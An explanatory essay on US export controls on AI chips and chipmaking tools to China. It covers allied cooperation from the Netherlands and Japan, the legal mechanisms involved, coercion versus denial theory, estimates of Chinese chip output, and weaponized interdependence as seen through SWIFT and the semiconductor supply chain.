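# Keeping allies in a technology embargo: economic coercion theory and the chip controls on China

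## Who makes the machines, and what the controls forbid

An export control is a law that requires a firm to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China, along with the machines China would need to make such chips itself. American law alone cannot do this. American firms design most AI chips and build many of the machines. But a Dutch firm is the only maker of the most advanced machine, Japanese firms compete with American firms to supply many of the others, and the factories that make the best chips are mainly in Taiwan and South Korea. So the United States government has spent years persuading, and sometimes pressuring, allied governments to restrict their own firms.

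The leading state in a technology embargo (the "primary sender" in much of the academic literature) organises the measures and presses other governments to join. A follower, or "secondary sender", is an ally that the leading state asks to join, and the target is the state the measures are aimed at. In the chip controls, the United States leads, China is the target, and the most important followers are the Netherlands and Japan. A chokepoint is a product or service that the target needs and that very few suppliers can provide. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, add Germany, South Korea and Taiwan to the list of countries that hold chokepoints.

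### From design to finished chip

A chip is a piece of silicon that can hold billions of tiny switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. Engineers design the circuit with specialised software. In the factory, a lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, that is coated with a light-sensitive film. Etching machines cut away material where the pattern has left gaps in the film, and deposition machines add new films of metal or insulator, some only a few atoms thick. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times over several months. Other firms, or the factory itself, then test the chips, cut them apart and package them. For an AI chip, packaging means joining the processor to stacks of fast memory.

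| Step | Leading firms |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm (US); design software from Synopsys and Cadence (US) |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), far ahead of Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Testing and packaging | Test machines from Advantest (Japan) and Teradyne (US); packaging by ASE and TSMC (Taiwan) and Amkor (US) |

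Other firms buy the machines for their factories. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make most of the memory.

Chipmaking machines identified with one country often depend on suppliers in others. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) notes that an ASML machine depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. Zeiss makes the optics and Trumpf the lasers. ASML's light sources come largely from a subsidiary in San Diego. The consulting firm Accenture, cited by Allen and Goldston, estimated that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer.

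The number of followers the leading state needs therefore depends on the manufacturing step. A factory cannot make the chip if it lacks even one essential kind of machine, so if one firm supplies that machine to the whole world, one government's cooperation is enough. Etching machines, however, are sold by firms in more than one country. If the United States stops Lam Research from selling them to a Chinese factory, the factory can turn to Tokyo Electron, and the American ban mostly shifts the order to Japan unless Japan bans the sale too.

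### Why lithography, and why servicing

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows a simple formula:

$$\text{smallest half-pitch} = k_1 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

The half-pitch, which is half the distance from one printed line to the next, equals k₁λ/NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ represents everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Their smallest half-pitch is therefore about 36 nanometres. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres and have a standard NA of 0.33, so their smallest half-pitch is about 10 nanometres.

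That gain is hard to get. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine keeps the whole light path in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin some 50,000 times a second. Only ASML sells such a machine.

A factory without EUV can still print lines closer together than one exposure allows by splitting a layer into two, three or four exposures, each slightly shifted. This takes more steps, introduces more errors and produces fewer good chips per wafer. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used immersion DUV in this way in 2023 to make the processor for a Huawei phone. The processor belongs to the generation that the industry calls "7 nanometre", a name that no longer refers to a measurement. Withholding EUV makes advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China but does not prevent their production, so the allies'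 argument has moved to immersion DUV.

It has also moved to servicing. A lithography machine has to align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres while the wafer and mask both move at high speed. Parts wear out, optics drift and software needs updates, so the manufacturer's engineers spend much of their time in customers' plants maintaining the machines. A sales ban stops China from adding machines, whereas a servicing ban gradually reduces the number that work well, including those that customers stockpiled before the sales ban. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), the MATCH Act, an American bill of April 2026, targets immersion DUV machines and support for equipment that China already has.

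### Licences, lists and the reach of American law

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale or set of sales. A government that requires a licence may still allow the sale. It may grant nearly all applications or announce that it will refuse them by default, and it can change its practice without changing the law. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for chips and chipmaking tools.

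Controls differ in what triggers the need for a licence. A list-based control covers goods that meet a technical description, whoever the buyer is. Sellers can avoid it with goods that fall just outside the description. After October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that the list did not cover. Allen and Goldston recount that BIS concluded these chips were nearly as good for training AI models and widened the list a year later. An end-user control covers named buyers. BIS keeps an Entity List of firms and institutions that sellers may supply only under licence, including Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the Chinese toolmaker Naura. This control does not cover companies that belong to a listed firm but are not on the list themselves.

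BIS can also restrict a good based on how it will be used. The October 2022 rules required a licence for otherwise unrestricted items if they would help a Chinese factory make processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips (NAND) with 128 layers or more. BIS has since revised these definitions. The rules also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if every machine involved was foreign. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, though the rule did not bind colleagues who were neither American citizens nor residents.

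These controls are ordinary law when they apply to American goods or people. The dispute with the allies is over foreign goods, which Washington controls through two rules. The de minimis rule applies to products because of the American content in them, and the foreign direct product rule applies because of the American technology used to make them.

American export law generally applies to a foreign-made machine bound for China if more than 25 percent of its value is American content that would itself need a licence for China. The threshold is 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran. Suppose a Dutch toolmaker sells a factory in Shanghai a €60 million machine containing an American laser that needs such a licence. If the laser is worth €6 million, the American share is 10 percent and the firm deals only with its own government. If the laser is worth €18 million, the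 share is 30 percent, American export law applies to the whole machine, and the firm might need a licence from Washington as well as one from The Hague.

Even without the laser, Washington can claim authority over the machine under the foreign direct product rule if the machine is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose key equipment is such a product. The rule applies only to the goods, buyers and destinations that BIS specifies, and BIS has added more over time. In May 2020 it used the rule against Huawei, whose processors TSMC was making in Taiwan with American tools, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

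In December 2024 BIS went further and claimed authority over specified foreign chipmaking machines that contain "any amount of U.S.-origin integrated circuits". Allen and Goldston treat this as an expansion of the foreign direct product rule, while the Commerce Department's announcement lists it as a de minimis rule with a threshold of zero. The classification matters less than the definition of a U.S.-origin chip. On Allen and Goldston's reading, a chip counts as American if an American machine helped to make it, which covers practically every chip in the world, so a single controller chip would be enough to bring a specified Dutch machine under U.S. authority.

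Yet the Dutch machine was exempt, because BIS excluded equipment exported from some thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. The MATCH Act is meant to end the exemption for allies that do not adopt equivalent controls. According to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group that supports the bill, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology if allies fail to adopt such controls within 150 days.

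This approach has a small precedent. In October 2023 BIS set the de minimis threshold at zero for two of ASML's older immersion models, the 1970i and the 1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, but exempted exports from countries that had their own controls on the machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licence for both models, and ASML went back to applying for licences in The Hague.

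The allies' own laws are narrower. Most rest on international lists such as that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to the Cold War committee CoCom. Adding an item to the Wassenaar list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out controls directed against any one state. Governments can go beyond these lists, however. The CSIS report shows that the Dutch did so in 2023 under an article of EU law that allows national controls for reasons of public security, and the Japanese under a foreign trade act of 1949. When the report came out in March 2025, the allies mostly lacked any counterpart to the foreign direct product rule or to the American controls on services, and none had publicly placed Chinese AI or chip firms on an end-user list. Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC that June. So when an ally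 declines to match an American control, a lack of legal powers is seldom the only reason, and its government's willingness also matters.

### The controls in order

- Mid-2019: after American lobbying, the Dutch government declines to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China.
- 7 October 2022: the United States restricts advanced chips, chipmaking tools and American support for advanced factories in China, without waiting for its allies.
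- 2023: following an unpublished understanding with Washington in January, Japan puts 23 types of chipmaking equipment under licence and the Netherlands does the same for some of ASML's immersion DUV machines.
- 2 December 2024: the United States adds 140 companies to the Entity List, restricts the fast memory used in AI chips and widens its claim over foreign-made tools.
- 30 October 2025: Presidents Trump and Xi agree a truce, under which Washington suspends for a year a new rule extending the Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed companies, and Beijing suspends new controls on rare earths.
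- April 2026: members of both parties introduce, in the U.S. Congress, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approves it on 22 April.

By late November, Congress was negotiating to attach the bill to the annual defence policy act, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). The Dutch government was by then lobbying openly against the bill. In 2023 it had criticised American restrictions and adopted its own, which it later tightened several times.

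American officials have been open about how much they depend on allied governments and about what the controls are for. Shortly after the October 2022 rules, one told Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said in December 2023 that America was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design and would not let it catch up. The Netherlands and Japan may well be safer if China's armed forces have worse chips, but the lead Raimondo described is American. ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), and every further control puts some of those sales at risk. Why would an ally continue to risk those sales for a policy that mainly benefits the United States?

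## Coercion or denial: two tests of whether a control works

An ally's return for those lost sales depends on the purpose of the controls. If Washington wants Beijing to change a policy, a Dutch minister can ask which one and expect sales to resume once Beijing gives way, but if the aim is for China to have fewer advanced chips, there is no similar point at which the minister can expect them to resume.

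### One instrument, two purposes

Coercion means imposing or threatening economic costs so that another government changes its policy. Coercive sanctions are presumed to end if the target complies, as the political scientist Daniel Drezner explains in EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024). Denial means withholding a good so that the target lacks a capability, whether or not its policy changes.

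The wording of a control rarely shows whether a government intends coercion or denial. In *Economic Statecraft* (1985), the political scientist David Baldwin argued for defining economic instruments by a government's means rather than its ends, and his *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999) restates the case. He uses "sanction" for any use of trade or financial policy to influence another country. A Dutch licence requirement for immersion machines is therefore the same instrument whether the Dutch government wants a concession from Beijing or only wants to keep the machines out of China. Anyone judging the result has to identify the goal first, and Baldwin insists on using the real goal, which may differ from the one politicians announce.

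Denial can be narrow or broad. Mastanduno (1993), in *Economic Containment*, a history of the Cold War committee CoCom, distinguishes a strategic embargo from economic warfare. A strategic embargo withholds goods that contribute directly to the target's military strength, while economic warfare restricts trade widely to weaken the economy that supports the military. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, prefers to treat the two as a continuum because the distinction is hard to maintain. In the analysis he draws on, a good is strategic if the target makes it inefficiently at home and it adds to the target's military potential, even indirectly. Almost all goods meet that definition, and in both world wars the belligerents ended up embargoing almost everything.

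The broader an embargo is, the more it burdens the allies that join it. In November 1950 Troy Perkins, an American diplomat working on China, wrote that real economic warfare would require a total embargo, and he worried about the strain on Britain in Hong Kong and France in Vietnam, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*.

American officials have described the chip controls as a narrow embargo but given them a broad aim. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a high fence around a small yard, and Thea Kendler of the Commerce Department of a "scalpel approach". But in September 2022 Sullivan said that in certain technologies America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) concludes that this nearly erased the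 distinction between civilian and military uses of advanced chips. The October 2022 rules cover a short list of goods but apply to every buyer in China, including firms with no military customers.

Biden's officials did not intend the controls as coercion. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease 2026), a study of 20 American pressure campaigns published by the think tank CNAS, reports that they thought American policy could not change China, and that Washington treated the controls as non-negotiable until recently. The second Trump administration has been more willing to bargain. It has also eased the controls on some AI chips, hoping to keep China "addicted" to American technology. That goal conflicts with denial, because China can become dependent only on chips it can buy.

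The American restriction of 2 December 2024 on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor, failed as coercion but worked as denial. Beijing gave up no part of its military or industrial programme, and the next day it banned exports of several minerals to the United States.

At first the rule also seemed to fail as denial, because Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before it took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to the research institute Epoch AI. But Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make roughly 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. Half will use slower memory, probably because Huawei could not get enough of the faster kind. China has not changed any policy, but it has fewer and weaker AI chips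 than it would have had without the rule.

### What each purpose demands of a coalition

A coercing coalition has to agree on a demand. *How not to sanction* (Drezner, 2022) blames past failures partly on senders who imposed crippling costs without saying clearly and consistently what they wanted. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) adds that the target must believe the sanctions will end when it complies. The members must therefore be able to lift their measures together as well as impose them together. Which goods they withhold matters less, provided that the loss hurts the target and it cannot easily buy elsewhere, so a country that sells China only cars could be a useful member.

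A denying coalition needs particular countries, namely the ones whose firms make the good. It needs no demand and no promise. What it needs is for every supplier to keep refusing, and a little notation makes clear why that is difficult. Let $D_t$ be the number of advanced chips that the controls deny China in year $t$:

$$D_t = Q_t^{\text{open}} - Q_t^{\text{controlled}}$$

Here $Q_t^{\text{open}}$ is the number of chips China would have under free trade and $Q_t^{\text{controlled}}$ the number it has under the controls. Suppose a follower values each denied chip at $v$ and its firms lose profits of $L_t$ that year. Leaving aside anything that Washington offers or threatens, the follower gains from taking part only while

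$$v \cdot D_t > L_t$$

Under coercion, $L_t$ falls to zero when the target concedes and trade resumes. If the ban costs a toolmaker €500 million a year and China gives in after three years, the toolmaker loses €1.5 billion in total. Under denial, it still loses €500 million in the tenth year, and its government has to defend the policy again every year.

A substitute from a Chinese firm or a supplier outside the coalition raises $Q_t^{\text{controlled}}$ and so shrinks $D_t$, but the follower may not recover its lost sales. A Chinese factory that has rebuilt its production line around Chinese machines has little reason to return to Tokyo Electron when Japan lifts the ban, so the follower can lose both the security benefit and the customer.

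Denial is also harder to observe than coercion. Everyone can see a government concede, but measuring denial requires knowing $Q_t^{\text{open}}$, the chips that China would have had without the ban, which cannot be observed. Ministers therefore have to estimate what the ban achieved, even though toolmakers can put their lost orders in a quarterly report. In 1983 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, quoted by Kilcrease, wrote that every export control policy brings "undeniable costs" and "uncertain benefits".

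### Why denial cannot be traded away

Suppose Beijing offers to buy more American soybeans if Washington lifts a ban on an AI chip. The offer may be what Washington hoped for if the ban was meant to extract concessions, but if it was meant to deny China the chip, accepting gives China what Washington wanted to withhold. China would also keep using the chips long after the soybeans were gone. Chipmaking machines last even longer, so a one-year truce that lets a factory buy ten of them adds to China's capacity for a decade or more. A later sales ban wouldn't remove those machines, though a ban on servicing would wear them down.

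A government may still decide that a concession is worth making. In the truce of October 2025, Washington let the subsidiaries of listed companies go on buying for a year in return for relief on rare earths. By Baldwin's reasoning, this can be a sound decision if the minerals are worth more than the denial Washington gives up to get them. The only concession Washington can offer without giving up existing denial is to refrain from a control it has not yet imposed.

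When Washington bargains over its own controls, allied governments find it hard to keep telling their toolmakers to give up Chinese orders for the sake of security. Kilcrease writes that the easing of the AI chip controls confused allies who had been ready to align more closely and left them asking what the American strategy was.

### How much the controls deny

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022, and Nvidia's own output at 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. This ratio measures the American lead and overstates the effect of the controls, because Huawei would trail Nvidia under free trade too. A cruder calculation comes closer to $D_t$. Before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, China and a few smaller markets brought in 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre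 revenue. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100 equivalents, about five times what Huawei makes. Smuggled chips and sales that Washington has since approved fill part of that gap.

Estimates of how many advanced processors China can make differ widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for processors of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites the newspaper Nikkei's sources, who put the whole country below 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. The estimates may differ partly because SemiAnalysis counts capacity and Nikkei counts output. A second firm, Hua Hong, has also begun 7-nanometre production, but heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts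 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Wafer counts mean little without the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The market researcher TrendForce estimates yields of around 20 percent on SMIC's newest processes, which rely heavily on repeated exposures. Most Chinese designers therefore stay with an older, more reliable process. Even so, about four in five of the AI chips SMIC makes for the designer Cambricon miss their targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

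A standard wafer has room for about 140 pieces of silicon of 400 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's current Ascend 950, and each Ascend 950 needs two. A wafer therefore gives 14 finished chips at a yield of 20 percent, compared with 42 at 60 percent. Even at 20 percent, the million or so Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would take only about 6,400 wafers a month, a third of Nikkei's lower figure. Poor yields make Huawei's processors expensive, but the shortage of memory limits how many it can make, as Epoch AI also finds.

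That shortage should ease. The Chinese memory maker CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Using SemiAnalysis forecasts, Epoch AI models an increase to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei could then make about a million H100 equivalents a year with Chinese HBM alone, little more than it makes now with the foreign stock and the slower memory, and about 1 percent of what Nvidia should be making by 2028. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents for 2030.

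Whether that would count as failure depends on what Washington wants to deny. If the goal is the largest possible lead, as Sullivan wanted, the controls would still be working in 2030, because Huawei's output would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028. But Huawei would be making at least 13 times as much computing power as today. If the goal is to keep the Chinese military from a particular use of AI that needs a fixed amount of computing power, the controls fail once China has enough for that use, however far ahead Nvidia is.

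China's chip factories still run mostly on foreign machines. Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* that Chinese tools made up about 35 percent of those installed in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier. The memory maker YMTC is aiming for 70 percent but still depends on foreign tools for its advanced products, according to Li (2026) in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*. Kilcrease attributes SMIC's 7-nanometre breakthrough of 2023 partly to stockpiled equipment. Unlike stockpiled memory chips, stockpiled machines keep producing, but they need parts, and TrendForce lists limits on importing spare parts among the reasons SMIC can add little output.

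China has begun making its own immersion DUV lithography machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), which names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had placed commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, as ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) points out. That forecast may still hold. James (2026), in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, puts output at roughly five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships more than a hundred a year. The machines must also align repeated exposures precisely enough for 7-nanometre chips, and James's follow-up, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026), puts the first viable Chinese machine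 of that kind at 2038.

According to the same article, Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need. Japanese firms dominate that market, so China would still need Japan even if it no longer needed ASML's immersion machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's best-known lithography firm, claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its machines for printing wafers are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Even if accurate, that figure doesn't measure how finely the machines print. Kilcrease gives 2030 as an optimistic date for working chips from a Chinese EUV prototype, and thinks replacing ASML's EUV machines would probably take more than a decade.

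### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Before the controls, many private Chinese chipmakers bought American, Dutch and Japanese tools because they were better, despite Beijing's plans. Critics argue that the controls took this choice away and gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked, ones willing to put up with bad machines. A toolmaker improves its product by running it on a real production line and working with the factory's engineers to fix what goes wrong. Since a factory cannot know what Washington will restrict next, it also has reason to buy Chinese machines for older chips that no rule covers, so foreign firms lose sales that the controls still allow.

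Defenders reply that Beijing had already decided to replace foreign technology. Its national chip fund dates from 2014 and its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* from 2015, years before the broad controls. Kilcrease notes that Beijing still pressed on with substitution after the second Trump administration eased the rules on AI chips. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who call substitution irreversible whether America tightens or relaxes its controls. China has an interest in Washington believing this, but SMIC's record quarterly revenue, nine-tenths of it from Chinese customers, makes it plausible.

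The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. The controls can reduce the number of advanced chips China has, which $D_t$ measures, while increasing the number it can make itself. Washington would then be denying China chips now but weakening its own ability to do so later.

The same spending by the target can also count as a success under one test and a failure under the other. Baldwin counts costs imposed on the target as a form of success even if the target never complies. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which an enemy buys a bullet and his opponent responds by buying a bulletproof vest. The bullet was a waste if the vest was cheap and a splendid investment if it was expensive. By that reasoning, Washington gains from the billions that Beijing spends on lithography. The comparison is limited, though, because a vest only protects its owner, whereas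 a Chinese toolmaker that catches up can sell machines to the rest of the world.

Data on which machines Chinese factories buy could narrow the disagreement. If the controls drive substitution, the Chinese-made share of purchases should have risen faster after October 2022 than before, and faster for the kinds of machine the controls cover than for others. If Beijing's own policy drives it, the share should have kept to its earlier path, with spending following the state plans. The comparison would still understate the effect of the controls, because factories that fear further rules also replace uncontrolled machines. Private firms' orders would be better evidence than those of state-owned factories, which buy Chinese machines when told to.

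Beijing's behaviour after the easing only weakly supports the defenders. A buyer whom Washington has cut off once may stay away after the ban ends. If so, even substitution that the controls caused would look irreversible. Wang's figures, which rise from 25 to 35 percent in a single year, fit either account because they combine all types of machine and start two years after the controls did.

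## Weaponized interdependence: power from controlling a network's central points

Denial fails if one capable supplier keeps selling, but Washington can pressure foreign suppliers because they depend on American parts and software. The political scientists Farrell and Newman described this kind of power in the journal *International Security* in 2019. They call it weaponized interdependence, which means using control over the central points of an economic network to watch others or cut them off.

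Earlier scholars had mostly studied dependence between pairs of countries. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman described how Nazi Germany used lopsided trade to pressure its smaller partners. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made "interdependence" a standard term in the 1970s. They expected such imbalances to shrink as the world economy became more connected, because new links would create rival centres. Farrell and Newman argue that the imbalances have instead grown in several important networks.

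### From convenient hubs to political power

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. The number of ties a node has is its degree. Farrell and Newman start from the premise that many economic networks grow unequal. In the standard model of such growth, called preferential attachment, a newcomer connects to an existing node $i$ with a probability proportional to that node's degree $k_i$:

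$$p_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

If newcomers choose banks in proportion to their existing ties, a bank with 100 ties is 100 times as likely to gain the next newcomer as a bank with one, and each gain improves its chances of another. Networks also centralize because a payment service becomes more useful to each member as more banks join, and because firms at the centre learn more than firms at the edge. Companies create these hubs because they are cheap and convenient, without thinking about what a government might do with them.

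Once a hub exists, its users find it hard to leave. A bank that moves to a better messaging system gains little unless the banks it deals with move too. Farrell and Newman think this keeps networks in place in the short to medium term, but not permanently.

The hubs are also concentrated in a few rich countries, above all the United States, whose firms led innovation when today's networks took shape. In finance, this concentration has lasted. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2021 collection of responses to the theory, cites research by Thomas Oatley and others showing that the United States became even more central to global capital markets after the 2008 crisis.

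To gain power from a hub, a state also needs legal authority over it and domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies, that allow the state to give the hub's operator orders. If the hubs lie in several countries, their governments may have to act together. A state that meets these conditions can collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also bar others from using the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

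### SWIFT and the internet

Farrell and Newman test their argument on SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to keep it out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year.

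An international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for data in 1992. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT complied, partly because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury secretly used the records for years to trace terrorist money. Europeans protested when they learned of this, but the dominant politicians in the EU quietly accepted the arrangement as long as Washington shared what it found. Expelling a country from SWIFT required both American and European action. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 after the EU, under American pressure, forbade it to serve them.

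Internet traffic passes through central points that a government can exploit, although the internet's early champions thought nobody could control it because data could always take another route. About 300 cables carry 97 percent of the traffic between continents, and one estimate has 70 percent of the world's web traffic passing through Northern Virginia. American intelligence agencies compelled technology companies to hand over foreigners' data and copied traffic from the cables. Allied governments objected but could not stop them. However, Washington lacked the means to make Google or Facebook cut a country off. Since the 1990s American law had left online firms largely to regulate themselves, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests.

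The United States therefore had the panopticon effect in both networks and the chokepoint effect only in finance. Farrell and Newman attribute the difference to domestic institutions, but the internet case is weak evidence for that. A government that does not want a power has no reason to build the institutions for it, so the case does not show whether the United States was unable to use the internet as a chokepoint or did not want to.

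They also say that the United States and its allies can use the financial chokepoint "so long as they agree". But in 2018 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again under threat of American sanctions, this time against the EU's wishes. If a firm fears Washington's penalties enough, Washington may not need the agreement of the firm's own government.

### The chip industry has several centres

Chips lack a single hub like SWIFT. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, treat the industry as four connected networks and measure how central each country is in each of them. Their measure is the sum of a country's ties with all others:

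$$S_i = \sum_{j} x_{ij}$$

For goods, $x_{ij}$ is the value of trade between countries $i$ and $j$ in 2019. For design, which trade statistics do not capture well, it is the number of times firms in one country cite another country's chip patents.

| Network | Most central countries |
|---|---|
| Design | United States, then Japan |
| Materials (silicon, hydrogen fluoride) | China |
| Production equipment | Japan, United States, Netherlands |
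| Assembled chips | Taiwan and South Korea as exporters, China as importer |

Beaumier and Cartwright argue that a state can use a hub in one network to control a hub in another, which they call cross-network weaponization. The United States was involved in only 13 percent of world trade in assembled chips. But other countries' firms cite American chip patents almost three times as often as Japanese ones, and American companies hold more than 95 percent of the market for chip design software.

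Their main evidence is the difference in effect between two American measures against Huawei. In 2019 Washington put the company on the Entity List, which stopped it from buying American chips. Huawei kept buying chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and the American chip industry complained that it was losing sales to no effect. In 2020 Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to those factories, so any that kept supplying Huawei risked losing access to American software and machines. Huawei's chairman put the cost at $30 billion a year, and the company fell from second place in world smartphone sales to below fifth.

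The target, the product and the suppliers were the same in both years, so the comparison is good evidence that the wider rule caused the different result. It is weaker evidence that American power comes from design, because patent citations show whose ideas a firm has used, and a government cannot withdraw a published idea. The 2020 rule also worked through American manufacturing machines, which Beaumier and Cartwright count in a different network, where the United States is only one of three leading exporters. Huawei's Chinese-made processor of 2023 showed that the effect did not last.

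The hub in lithography is the Dutch company ASML. Trade figures barely show this because they combine lithography machines with other equipment. In 2019 the Netherlands supplied 7 percent of China's imports of chipmaking equipment and 28 percent of Taiwan's. Washington has power over ASML much as it did over SWIFT, through facilities in the United States. SWIFT was a Belgian cooperative with a data centre in Virginia. ASML's light sources come largely from San Diego, which helps bring its machines under the American rules on foreign-made goods.

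This power is harder to use than the power over SWIFT, however. The threat to cut off ASML's American light sources works best if Washington never has to carry it out, because without them ASML could not build machines for TSMC, Samsung or Intel, and the American companies that rely on those factories would suffer too.

Washington also sees less of the chip trade than it saw of bank transfers. Governments learn who is buying which machine from licence applications. When ASML resumed applying to the Dutch government for export licences for two of its immersion lithography models in 2024, the Dutch received that information first, and Washington had to rely on them to share it.

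### Why supply chains are harder to weaponize than finance

In Foreign Affairs, critics of the October 2022 controls cited semiconductors as proof that countries "cannot easily weaponize interdependence", especially in supply chains. In a 2022 interview with the magazine Japan Spotlight, Henry Farrell himself limited the concept of weaponized interdependence to cases in which the target has no plausible alternative supplier, and he doubted that any other sector is as centralised as finance. He added that nobody has a full map of the world's supply chains, so governments may still come across unnoticed chokepoints.

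A dispute between Japan and South Korea shows how a government can lose control of a supply chain. In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three chemicals that chipmakers need, after South Korean courts ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Beaumier and Cartwright cite estimates that Japan made about 70 percent of the world's chip-grade hydrogen fluoride and 90 percent of the other two chemicals. South Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from China and purified it at home, and it found a source of light-sensitive coatings in Belgium. Some Japanese firms moved production abroad to keep their customers. In 2021, South Korea's chip exports were only 1.2 percent below their 2018 peak.

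Japan slowed these sales but never banned them, so the episode is limited evidence about a full cut-off. It shows that the Japanese government had more control over its territory than over its firms. An American rule that still applies after technology crosses a border is meant to keep firms from avoiding controls by operating abroad.

Two differences between payments and machines help explain the critics' doubts. A Chinese etching machine is useful to the first factory that installs it, whereas a rival to SWIFT is useless until many banks join. Chipmakers can also stockpile machines, which banks cannot do with future payments. But the difficulty in building a rival payment system is mostly persuading people to use it, while an EUV machine poses physics and engineering problems that money alone has not solved. Drezner notes that newcomers are generally less able to disrupt technologies with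 huge fixed costs, which favours whoever controls lithography.

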